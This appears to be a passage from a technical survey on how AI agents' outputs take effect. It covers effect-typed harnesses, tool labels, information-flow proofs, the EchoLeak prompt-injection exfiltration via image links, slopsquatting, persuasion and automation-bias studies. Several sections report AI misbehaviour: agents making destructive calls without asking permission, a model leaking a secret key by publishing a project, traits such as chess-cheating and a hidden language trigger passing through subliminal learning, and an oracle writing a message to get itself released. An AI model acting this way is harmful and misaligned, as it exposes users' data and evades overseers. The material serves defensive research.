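| Model | Airline, tool calls | Airline, TACIT | Retail, tool calls | Retail, TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
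| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, MiniMax fixed 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tool calls. In the customer-service tests, at most 8% of the programs failed to compile and needed a retry.

These results are consistent with ELBA's large loss. They mainly measure the loss from writing typed code, which seems to be small. ELBA's loss appeared when the researchers turned on a strict policy, and a similar policy in TACIT might cause about as large a loss.

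Odersky and colleagues exclude several problems from their guarantee:

- **Wrong answers.** An agent can follow every rule and still miscount the clauses in a contract.
- **Timing.** A function could take longer for some secrets than for others, as mentioned earlier.
- **External commands.** If an agent starts another program, Scala's types don't apply to what that program does. TACIT can only check the command against a list of allowed ones. An allowed build tool, for instance, may run scripts that the agent has just edited. The researchers recommend an operating-system sandbox as a second layer.

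The guarantee also assumes that the compiler and TACIT's own library are correct and, as discussed earlier, that the helper model is stateless.

### Effects that a tool's author declares

ELBA and TACIT check code that the agent writes. Many agents instead call tools that other people wrote and run on their own servers, where the agent's compiler can't check the code. The harness often has to rely on the tool author's description alone.

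The tool labels in the Model Context Protocol are a standard form of such a description. A post by Model Context Protocol (2026) explains the four that describe behavior:

| Label | Meaning | Assumed if the author leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool doesn't modify its environment | no |
| `destructiveHint` | its changes may be destructive | yes |
| `idempotentHint` | repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | no |
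| `openWorldHint` | it deals with outside systems or people | yes |

By default, an unlabeled tool counts as potentially destructive. But a label is only a hint, since a tool marked read-only could still delete files. The Model Context Protocol reference page *Class ToolAnnotations* therefore tells programmers never to base decisions about using a tool on labels from an untrusted server. A label changes only when its author edits it, unlike an effect in a Koka type, which comes from the code and changes with it.

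A tool's author can also mislead users without meaning to. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that its author describes as writing text to a file, but that also sends the length of the text to a usage-statistics service. For a company with secret source code, even the length could be a leak.

Adam and colleagues propose to analyze a tool's code automatically and list its effects, much as a compiler would. The analysis would find the undisclosed message, but it can't determine which file the tool will write to, because the agent chooses the path during the call. The tool's author must therefore also wrap each effect in a small sandbox that checks the path at run time, and the analysis confirms that no sandbox is missing. Users also need evidence that the server runs the code that was analyzed. The researchers have so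 far tried a prototype on one real tool server.

Even a complete list of a tool's effects may not show whether the tool is safe to use. Li and colleagues describe an email add-on whose code always sends a message, with written instructions for what the model should put in it. The instructions contain a fixed template in a harmless version, but tell the model to copy in a password in a malicious one. Analyzing the code gives the same result for both versions because their code is identical. Li and colleagues conclude that the harness has to check each call just before it runs, when the actual message is available.

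Steps that each look harmless can also leak a secret when combined, as in Cordon's outage example. Adam and colleagues observed Claude 4.5 Haiku copy a configuration file containing a secret key into a new project and later publish the whole project. The user could not have learned of this risk from a label on either tool.

### Whether agents act on labels

A correct label helps only if someone or something acts on it. In two papers from late 2026, Alexander Kovalenko and Artem Redchych of the Czech Technical University in Prague studied whether models act on correct labels.

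In October, *Small agents should know what their tools do* labeled every tool in a simulated office as pure, read, write or destructive, and trained small models to ask the user before any destructive call. On 547 tasks in an online shop that the training hadn't covered, one model's success rate rose from 74% to 83% after training. But it also paid, canceled or refunded without asking 24 times, up from 7 before training. When the training also included the labels in the tool descriptions, this happened 19 times, but the difference between 19 and 24 could be due to chance. The model had apparently learned to ask about particular office tools more than about destructive actions in general.

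*CAREFUL-BENCH* (Kovalenko and Redchych, November 2026) determined the effects of 128 simulated functions by running each one and comparing the state before and after. It found that 79 only read state and 49 write to it. This kind of test can prove that a function writes but not that it never does, because it covers only the situations the researchers tried.

They then added the labels to the function descriptions for eight models, without telling the models to use them. No model's task success rate changed measurably. Unrequested destructive calls fell slightly for three models and rose for five. In another condition, a simulated user answered the models' questions. Of 712 conversations that required a destructive action, no model completed more than 6 with permission for every such action.

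Showing a model a label therefore seems to have little effect. A harness can do more with the same label, for instance by pausing before every tool marked destructive, regardless of how the model responds to the label. This works only if the label is accurate, so it must come from a trusted author or be checked against the code.

### Whether the policy is right

A successful type check establishes that $\varepsilon \subseteq A$, so the program has no unauthorized effects. Someone still has to choose $A$, and the type check can't show whether that choice was a good one. Adam and colleagues explicitly assume that a correct policy already exists, and Zhou and colleagues promise only that no violation of "the enforced policy" gets through.

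People can agree on what an agent did and still disagree about whether a policy should forbid it. In 29 runs of ELBA's stress test, AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted the attack as successful because the agent had visited a web address chosen by the attacker. ELBA's policy allowed the visit because the address contained no private data. The researchers reviewed all 29 runs, found no security violation and counted the attacks as resisted.

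A policy can also restrict effects correctly but fail to cover what matters to the user. For example, the bibliography agent can fill a reading list with real papers on the wrong subject. If capabilities come from the user's request, as in PACE, a user who asks for something harmful also authorizes it.

### Whether the returned value is harmful

Like any pure function, a program of type `Int` can return a wrong number, or one that reveals a secret. If a programmer put a password in the prompt, the returned number could encode it. TACIT's wrapper guards against such leaks by keeping any result that depends on a secret inside it, but a plain `Int` has no such protection.

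A type check restricts text even less. A program of type `String` could have no effects, pass the check and still return the command that deletes the files.

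## When programs act on a model's text

If a model returns the text `=1+2`, a text editor displays those four characters, while a spreadsheet treats them as a formula and displays 3. The model call is the same in both cases. The program that receives the string determines whether it is stored as data or run as code, so an engineer who knows only that a model "only returns a string" can predict little about what will happen.

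| Program that reads the text | What it treats the text as | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Text editor | characters | words on a screen |
| Command shell | a command | deleted files |
| Web browser | a page | requests to other websites |
| Database | a query | changed or erased records |
| Server | a configuration file | a login page open to anyone |
| Training software | examples to imitate | new weights in another model |

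### From returned text to a changed file

Suppose the model in Zhou and colleagues' bibliography agent returns this text:

```
do hits  <- dblpSearch "differential privacy"
   entry <- dblpFetchBib (head hits)
   appendToBibFile entry
```

The text leads to a changed file in four steps:

1. The model call ends. The harness holds three lines of text, and the bibliography is as it was.
2. The Haskell type checker parses the text into a program and confirms that it uses only the permitted operations. The bibliography still hasn't changed.
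3. The Haskell interpreter runs the first two lines, which send requests to the DBLP database.
4. The interpreter reaches `appendToBibFile`. The library code behind that name asks the operating system to write the entry, and the file changes.

The interpreter makes the change in step 4. The change is a direct effect of the installation as a whole but a downstream effect of the model call, because another program acted on the model's output.

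### A chat reply that sent private data

Chat programs often display formatted text, which can include images. To show an image, the browser has to request it from the server named in the image's address. Microsoft (2025) describes an attack in which a prompt injection gets the model to write an image address that points to the attacker's server and contains private data. When the browser displays the reply, it sends the data to the attacker.

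In January 2025, the startup Aim Security found a weakness of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and documents. The company named it EchoLeak. An attacker only had to send the user an email with hidden instructions for Copilot. The user didn't have to click anything, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) lists automatically fetched images among the features that the attack used. The Spanish cybersecurity institute's entry on the weakness, *CVE-2025-32711* (INCIBE, 2025), gives it a critical severity score of 9.3.

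Microsoft took five months to fix a flaw in Copilot, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). It tried to fix it in April and found further problems in May. The company said the flaw had not affected any customers.

The effect was disclosure, which required no change to the user's files. It happened as the reply appeared on the screen, so even a careful user could not have prevented it by reading the reply first.

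### Software packages that don't exist

Programmers build on packages, ready-made code that they download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models that write code sometimes name packages that don't exist. Normally the installer reports an error, but anyone with an email address can register a new package, and neither registry reviews first uploads. If an attacker has registered the invented name, the installer downloads the attacker's code, which then runs on the programmer's computer. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

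In the newest measurement, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) asked five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 about 40,000 programming questions each. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names they mentioned didn't exist. Churilov revised the paper in November after checking the names against the live registries. Spracklen and colleagues had asked models from 2023 and 2024 the same questions and found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. The best rate has barely moved, although the one open-weight model Churilov tested now does about as well as the others. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found a much higher average rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some of them very small.

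All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 package names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. Few people seem to have tried this so far. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that had previously hosted malware.

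A name that is correct for one program can be wrong for another. Python programs import the image library Pillow as `PIL`, but the install command must use `Pillow`. Churilov removed 26 entries from an earlier list of invented names shared across models, because the models had used them only in correct import lines.

An install command can also become dangerous after the model writes it. The same command may produce an error in April and install malware in June because the registry has changed.

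### Text that trains another model

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. The training software adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to write similar text. Cloud and colleagues discovered that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from text unrelated to the trait, an effect known as subliminal learning. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original result. A teacher told to prefer owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on them began to prefer owls too. This worked when both came from the same base model, but not when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

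Dubiński and colleagues then tested traits that matter more than a favorite animal. They altered a teacher so that it always tried to cheat in a chess game it could win only by hacking the software. Students trained on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The cheating teacher's numbers caused the increase, since students trained on numbers from ordinary or randomly altered teachers tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games.

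In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. The student's training data contained only numbers, yet the student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. A tester who didn't know about the trigger could easily have missed this behavior.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how numbers can carry a preference. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations. Let $h(p, x)$ be the activations for instructions $p$ and question $x$. Telling the teacher to love cats shifts them, on average over many questions, by

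$$v = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h(p_{\text{cats}}, x) - h(p_{\text{neutral}}, x)\right]$$

The shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. When the student learns to write the same numbers, its own activations move in nearly the same direction, which also affects what it writes about animals. When the researchers removed the shift while the teacher was writing, the student picked up almost none of the preference. Models from different families represent concepts differently, which explains why the trait didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to Qwen.

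But the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, one student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. The rate before training was 8.9%.

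A model may not need to write text to pass on a trait. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge model can pass on a trait through the scores it gives to a student model's own attempts, though only in some of the settings it tested. On the evidence so far, subliminal learning is a real but unreliable way for traits to pass between models. Developers who use LoRA to train a model on text from a closely related one have the most reason to worry about it.

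### Noninterference

In EchoLeak, an outsider's email influenced what the assistant wrote, and private documents influenced a request sent to an outsider. A program without such unwanted influences satisfies a condition called noninterference.

Let $p$ stand for the inputs that may affect a protected output, and $q$ for those that must not. A program $f$ satisfies noninterference if

$$f(p, q) = f(p, q') \quad \text{for all } p, q, q'$$

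where $f$ gives only the protected output. To protect secrets, one takes $q$ to be the secret and $f$ to be everything an outsider can observe. To guard against prompt injection, $q$ is the untrusted text and $f$ is a list of sensitive actions, such as payments.

Noninterference differs from purity. A function that returns the password it receives is pure, but it violates noninterference if outsiders can read the result. A program that emails everyone the same greeting has side effects but satisfies noninterference.

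The following program has two inputs, a secret balance and a public limit:

```
low = True
rich = True
if balance > limit: low = False
if low: rich = False
if rich: send_email("m@example.com", "hello")
```

With a limit of 500, two balances give these results:

| | Balance 900 | Balance 100 |
|---|---|---|
| After the first `if` | `low` is False | `low` is True |
| After the second `if` | `rich` is True | `rich` is False |
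| Output | email sent | no email |

The public input is the same in both runs but the output differs, so the program violates noninterference. The recipient learns that the balance is above 500, although the message doesn't mention it.

A system that marks variables as secret while the program runs can miss this leak. With a balance of 900, it marks `low` as secret because the balance determined its new value. The program then skips the line that would change `rich`, so `rich` stays marked public and the system allows the email. The underlying trick has been known since 1974, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports such a leak in CaMeL, a leading defense against prompt injection.

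Testing can't fully rule out such leaks either. A log of one run doesn't show what would have happened with a different secret. Language models add randomness, so a tester has to compare the probabilities of outputs rather than single outputs. Li and colleagues point out that a finite number of runs can't settle that comparison for every possible input.

### What the LLMbda calculus proves

Garby and colleagues' LLMbda is a small programming language for agents. A program can send a prompt to a model, parse the reply as code and run it. Every value carries a label, such as "secret" or "untrusted", and results computed from a value inherit its label. The conversation with the model has a label too. If a secret determines whether the program adds a message to a public conversation, LLMbda stops the program before it adds the message.

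Stopping can itself reveal something, because the run might have continued with a different secret. The theorem therefore allows a secret to affect whether a run finishes. Let $\mu(r)$ and $\nu(r)$ be the probabilities of a visible result $r$ under two different secrets. Garby and colleagues prove that some $\omega$ always exists with

$$\mu(r) \le \omega(r), \quad \nu(r) \le \omega(r) \quad \text{for every } r, \qquad \sum_r \omega(r) \le 1$$

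Suppose a program answers yes 60% of the time and no 40% of the time with one secret, and gives each answer 50% of the time with another. Then $\omega$ would have to be at least 0.6 for yes and 0.5 for no. These add up to 1.1, which is more than 1, so the theorem rules the program out. If the program instead answered yes 50% of the time and no 40% of the time with the second secret, and gave no result the remaining 10% of the time, the values 0.6 and 0.4 would work. When every run finishes, the probabilities must be identical for both secrets.

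The proof compares the real program with an imaginary version that replaces any computation with an empty value as soon as it depends on a secret. The imaginary version behaves the same way for every secret and produces each visible result at least as often as the real program does, so its probabilities can serve as $\omega$.

The theorem covers every program in the language, including those that run code a model has written, and it assumes nothing about the model's replies. The proof assistant Lean checked the proof. The interpreter described in the proof is also the harness that calls the model, so there isn't the usual gap between a proven design and the software people run. But the proof represents the world simply, treating all data sources and tools as part of the program, and the guarantee depends on developers labeling the sources correctly.

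Strict noninterference would block many useful tasks, as ELBA's strict policy did. LLMbda therefore has an `endorse` operation, which relabels an untrusted value as trusted. In Garby and colleagues' example, a separate conversation reads an email and returns one tag from a fixed list, and the program endorses the tag for use as a subject line. The email's sender can influence which tag is returned but can't write the subject line. A second theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data never weakens the protection of secrets.

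In tests on simulated banking tasks, attacks on an agent written in LLMbda succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. About two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack were easy to resist, because the agent had planned its steps before reading the attacker's text and the plan didn't include the action the attacker needed. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without `endorse`, the agent would have resisted both attacks, but it also couldn't have paid a genuine bill from a file. In runs without attacks, the agent completed 36 of 48 using GPT-5.2, while CaMeL completed 18 with its policies on and 32 with them off.

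### Checking text before another program reads it

Most developers have no such proof and use simpler measures. One is to treat a model's output as untrusted data. The receiving program may store or display the text, but it doesn't run it or fetch the addresses in it. Microsoft prefers measures of this kind, which it calls deterministic, because they block a particular route every time, whereas a classifier that looks for injections only makes them less likely to succeed. After an outside researcher reported a leak through images, the company blocked that route and then similar ones, such as certain untrusted links. Blocking one route leaves others open, though, and EchoLeak got around several existing defenses.

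If a program has to insert the text into a page or a query, it can first escape the text by replacing characters that have a special meaning. In a web page, `<` begins an instruction to the browser, so the program replaces it with `&lt;`, which displays a less-than sign. The browser then shows an instruction to load an image as ordinary characters and does not request the image. stack.watch's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces a definition of injection as a failure to neutralize such special elements before passing text to another component.

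Each program that reads text has its own special characters, so text that is safe in a web page can still alter a database query. When a language model reads the text, there is no definite set of characters to escape, because instructions and data are both ordinary language. Microsoft's Spotlighting technique marks or encodes outside text to help a model distinguish data from instructions, but Microsoft classes it as a measure that only reduces the likelihood of an attack.

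Developers can also accept only output in a checked format, such as a date, a whole number or one item from a list, which blocks free-text commands. An attacker can still choose which item on a list of $n$ is returned. Each answer then conveys at most $\log_2 n$ bits, or 3 bits for eight items, and repeated answers convey more. The check also doesn't verify that the chosen item is the right one.

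An installer could accept only package names already in the registry, but that would let through a malicious package that an attacker has registered. Other remedies make models invent fewer names. *PackMonitor* (2026) monitors package names while the model is writing them. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* found that supplying models with retrieved reference material cut the package hallucination rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%.

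Format checks do little against subliminal learning. Nief and colleagues kept only sequences of three-digit numbers and separators, and the preferences still passed to the students. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), existing defenses require developers to know which trait to look for. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) instead looks for acquired traits in how training changed the student's weights. This method doesn't require the training data, but it can be used only after the student has learned the trait.

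Where Microsoft can't block or detect a harmful effect reliably enough, it asks for the user's consent first, as the approval handler does for Dana's email.

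## When people act on a model's text

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to free up disk space, and the reply contains a command that deletes a folder of the user's work. If a harness runs the command, the deletion is a direct effect of the installation. If the user copies and runs the command, the same files disappear, but a person decided to run it. Whether the deletion is still an effect of the model depends on what "effect" means, and there are three reasonable answers.

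### Three answers

A programmer would say no. The call took in a question and returned text, leaving the folder in place: $f(a, s) = (v, s)$. The user ran the command afterward, in a separate step with the text as one of its inputs. In terms of the agent loop, the user took the place of the handler. This answer is exact, and it shows an engineer that a check belongs between the text and the action.

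The causal answer is yes if the user would have acted differently after reading different text. Let $D(y)$ be what a reader does after reading text $y$. The text made a difference, compared with some other text $y'$, if

$$D(y) \neq D(y')$$

The result depends on the choice of $y'$. Compared with a reply that contained a harmless command, the reply caused the deletion. Compared with no reply at all, it may not have, because the user might have searched the web and found the same bad command on a forum. Nobody can observe both $D(y)$ and $D(y')$ for one person at one moment. Researchers therefore give different texts to randomly chosen groups, score what people do as a number (1 for signing a petition, say, and 0 for not signing) and compare the averages:

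$$\mathbb{E}[D(y)] - \mathbb{E}[D(y')]$$

Who is responsible depends on what the reader knew and was free to choose. An experienced programmer who recognizes the command and runs it anyway is responsible for the loss. A novice who asked because they can't read commands had little chance of catching the mistake, so more of the responsibility falls on the company that offered the chatbot for such questions.

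| Who ran the command | Did the model call change the files? | Would a harmless reply have saved them? | Who is mainly responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert who understood it | no | yes | the expert |
| A novice who trusted it | no | yes | the company, at least in part |
| Someone already set on deleting the folder | no | no | that person |

People often use the answer to one question to settle a different one. "It only returned text" is a good reply to an engineer who asks whether the model call needs a sandbox, but it doesn't help estimate how many folders people will delete if the model gives a million of them the same text.

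The EU's AI Act starts from the causal answer, defining an AI system partly by its outputs, such as "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions that can influence physical or virtual ...". The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) say this element emphasizes that AI systems "are not passive". A chatbot without any tools therefore meets this part of the definition. The guidelines also say that a recommendation, which a person evaluates, becomes a decision if software applies it automatically. The output can be the same in both cases, as with the email under different handlers.

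The Act's ban on manipulation adds a test closer to the responsibility answer. *Article 5* prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that lead people to a harmful decision "that they would not have otherwise taken", but only if the techniques appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone.

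### How far a conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports randomized experiments on 76,977 UK adults that measured how much text from 19 models changed people's political opinions. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, opinions ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month after a chat with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of its effect remained.

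The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information. The most persuasive of eight strategies was to concentrate on facts and evidence, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But 62% of the claims one version of GPT-4o made under this strategy were accurate, compared with 78% under the others. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, since telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive.

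A second set of experiments compared models with skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited laypeople, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They offered prizes of up to £1,000 and let the debaters choose the issues and prepare in advance. Some debaters returned for a second round after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. The control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

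| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. With the AI limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, so its advantage seems to come from how much it can say in the time available.

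When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Giving an opinion on a questionnaire is also different from acting. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 people to consider signing real petitions with their name and email address. A conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Some effects were much smaller. Participants gave about 8 pence more of a bonus payment to the organization behind the petition. They also clicked a screen 2.3 more times, out of a possible 100, to raise money for it, but this result was no longer significant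 when the researchers excluded one of the eight petitions.

Changes in opinion were almost uncorrelated with signing ($r = 0.05$ in the first experiment). Supplying facts about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing opinions and the least effective for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the models may have prompted them to act on views they already held.

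In the comparison with canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. People who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

These experiments show how a model can influence paid participants when it is instructed to persuade them. They are weaker evidence about ordinary use, where people can close the window. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared models with human persuaders. Results differed widely between the studies, and the choice of model, the design of the conversation and the subject could explain most of the variation.

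### Following wrong advice

Most people who consult a chatbot want help, and the more common danger is that it gives them a wrong answer by mistake. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and let some of them consult a chatbot secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, access to a correct chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points compared with working alone, and a faulty one lowered it by 15. Participants accepted the faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*.

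Wrong advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports experiments that asked about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, because the model nearly always got these wrong. In one experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, while those who could ask for AI advice declined 3% of the time. In another, access to the advice cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100.

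Financial incentives helped only a little. When each correct answer earned 10 cents and each wrong one cost 10 cents, people asked for advice slightly less often. With these incentives, people with access to AI got 17% right, compared with 33% for people without it. Showing the advice automatically, as search engines now do, had much the same effect as letting people ask for it.

Feedback makes a larger difference. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five science, logic and probability questions with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the last one, it always disagreed with the participant. The researchers then counted how often people switched to its answer:

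| | Assistant always right before | Assistant always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Participants got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

People learned whom to trust when they got feedback, but without it the assistant's record made no reliable difference. Feedback protected people less when they were unsure of their own answer. One experiment ended with the question each participant was least confident about. On that question, 61% followed an assistant they had just seen fail four times in a row, whereas chance switching would have produced about 40%.

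People are not always so easy to mislead. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with AI help, and found that wrong advice misled them in only 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the correct answer. They more often failed to use correct advice, missing 3.9% of their chances to benefit from it. Rates from different experiments are hard to compare, partly because Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately chose questions that both the model and most participants would get wrong. Their figures therefore don't measure how often AI misleads people in everyday life.

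### Calculators and encyclopedias

If a reader's action counts as an effect of the text, then calculators and encyclopedias have effects too. An engineer who relies on a faulty calculator may build a weak bridge, and a traveler may miss a ferry because of an error in a printed timetable. Critics of the causal answer can fairly object that it makes almost everything dangerous and so doesn't explain why anyone should worry about AI in particular.

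The first half of the objection is correct. The causal answer applies to every text that anyone uses, and it establishes only that an effect exists, not how large it is or whether it is harmful. The AI Act doesn't use influence to distinguish AI from ordinary software. According to the European Commission, standard spreadsheets fall outside the Act's definition of AI because they follow rules that people wrote, although a spreadsheet can influence a company's decisions.

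Defenders of the causal answer can reply that a chatbot differs from an encyclopedia in that it adapts to the reader, it works at a larger scale, and its developers may have selected its text for its influence on readers.

The evidence on adaptation is mixed. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message by the same model. But a conversation also contains more information than a short message, so adaptation might not explain the difference. Giving a model personal details about the reader, such as age and political views, added only 0.43 points.

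A model's errors can affect many people, as an encyclopedia's can. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week by early 2026. If one in a thousand of them acted on the same bad advice, that would be 700,000 people. An encyclopedia's readers all see the same page, so one careful reader can find an error and get it corrected for everyone. Chatbot replies are private and vary between users, which makes a shared error harder to notice.

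The clearest difference between a persuasive model and a calculator is that the model's output is selected for its influence on the user. A calculator's designers choose circuits that add correctly, regardless of what the user will do with the sum. In one of the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a model write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. A second model, trained on tens of thousands of earlier conversations, predicted which reply would change the participant's opinion most, and the software sent that one. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and their claims 2.2 percentage points less accurate. Commercial models became about 0.6 points more persuasive. Like the airport program that scores messages by their effect on the traveler, this software could be a pure function.

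Advertisers also test which wording sells, so selecting text for its influence is not unique to AI. *Recital 29* of the AI Act says that lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. It is more useful to distinguish text that someone chose because it is correct from text that someone chose because of what readers will do than to separate AI from other sources. Developers can select for influence without meaning to, for example if training on users' approval teaches a model to flatter.

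Shaw and Nave instead attribute the difference to the user. Someone with a calculator hands over one defined task and keeps control of the problem, while someone in "cognitive surrender" adopts the AI's judgment as their own. This risk is real, but many people also accept a calculator's result without checking it, and they are usually right to because calculators almost never make mistakes.

### The reader as a safeguard

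Having a person review the text before it takes effect works best when the person has information the model lacks or can easily see what is wrong. A user who approves the email to Dana knows when the meeting is and will probably notice the wrong time. A programmer will notice a command that deletes the wrong folder. But a patient may have asked about a dose because they don't know the right one, so they may have nothing to compare a wrong answer with.

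Reviewers make two kinds of mistake, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). A reviewer who rejects more advice may just replace the first mistake with the second. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode an AI in 30.5% of trials, and the AI had been right in about two-thirds of those. Richer interfaces made people agree with the AI more often but didn't help them distinguish good advice from bad.

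Suppose an assistant makes a harmful mistake in 50 of every 1,000 replies. If a reviewer overrules wrong answers 20% of the time, 40 of the 50 mistakes get through. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, the share of wrong answers that participants overruled rose from 20% to 42% with cash rewards and immediate feedback, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. At that rate, 29 mistakes would still get through.

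The more claims a model makes, the harder its text is to review. In the experiments with debaters, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. At one minute per claim, checking them all would take 37 minutes, more than twice as long as the typical conversation. People can't rely on intuition to catch false claims, either. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation ($r = 0.05$) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' impression that their partner had lied or made things up.

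Expertise only partly helps people judge AI advice. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the odds of being talked out of an answer fell by about 11% for each additional 10 points of confidence in it. But confident people can also be wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* found that a team's skill at answering questions didn't predict its skill at using AI, and that some strong teams ignored advice they should have taken. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the correct advice 64.5% of the time, so a second AI opinion can reinforce an error as well as expose it.

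People review an assistant's work less carefully when they trust it, even if that trust is reasonable. If an assistant is right 99 times out of 100, reading every reply closely seems like a waste of time, and the reviewer may have stopped before the bad one arrives. Jones and colleagues found that reliance on AI was high from the first conversations and fell only after participants saw evidence of errors. In a separate experiment, participants followed AI advisors 83% of the time and human advisors 65% of the time. Even those who noticed that an assistant was often wrong could not tell whether it was making mistakes or had instructions to mislead them.

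*Article 14* of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help human overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness alone is probably a weak remedy. Jones and colleagues warned participants that the advisor might be wrong and told them to think critically, yet most still followed the assistant that had failed four times. The warning may have helped somewhat, since the experiment had no unwarned group for comparison. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers neglects the design of systems and the settings in which people use them. The experiments support this concern, since quick feedback changed people's behavior far more than payments did. Many users never get such feedback. Someone who takes bad career advice may not find out for years, and may not know what to blame when they do.

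### Limiting how much an answer can say

Designers can also make the reader's job easier by limiting what the system may say. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an oracle that is perfectly sealed off except for its answers. They note that even then "the AI can affect the world through its answers." In the worst case they assume, the oracle is extremely intelligent, gets its highest reward if someone releases it, and has at least one possible message that would lead to its release. Such an oracle will write that message if it is allowed to write anything.

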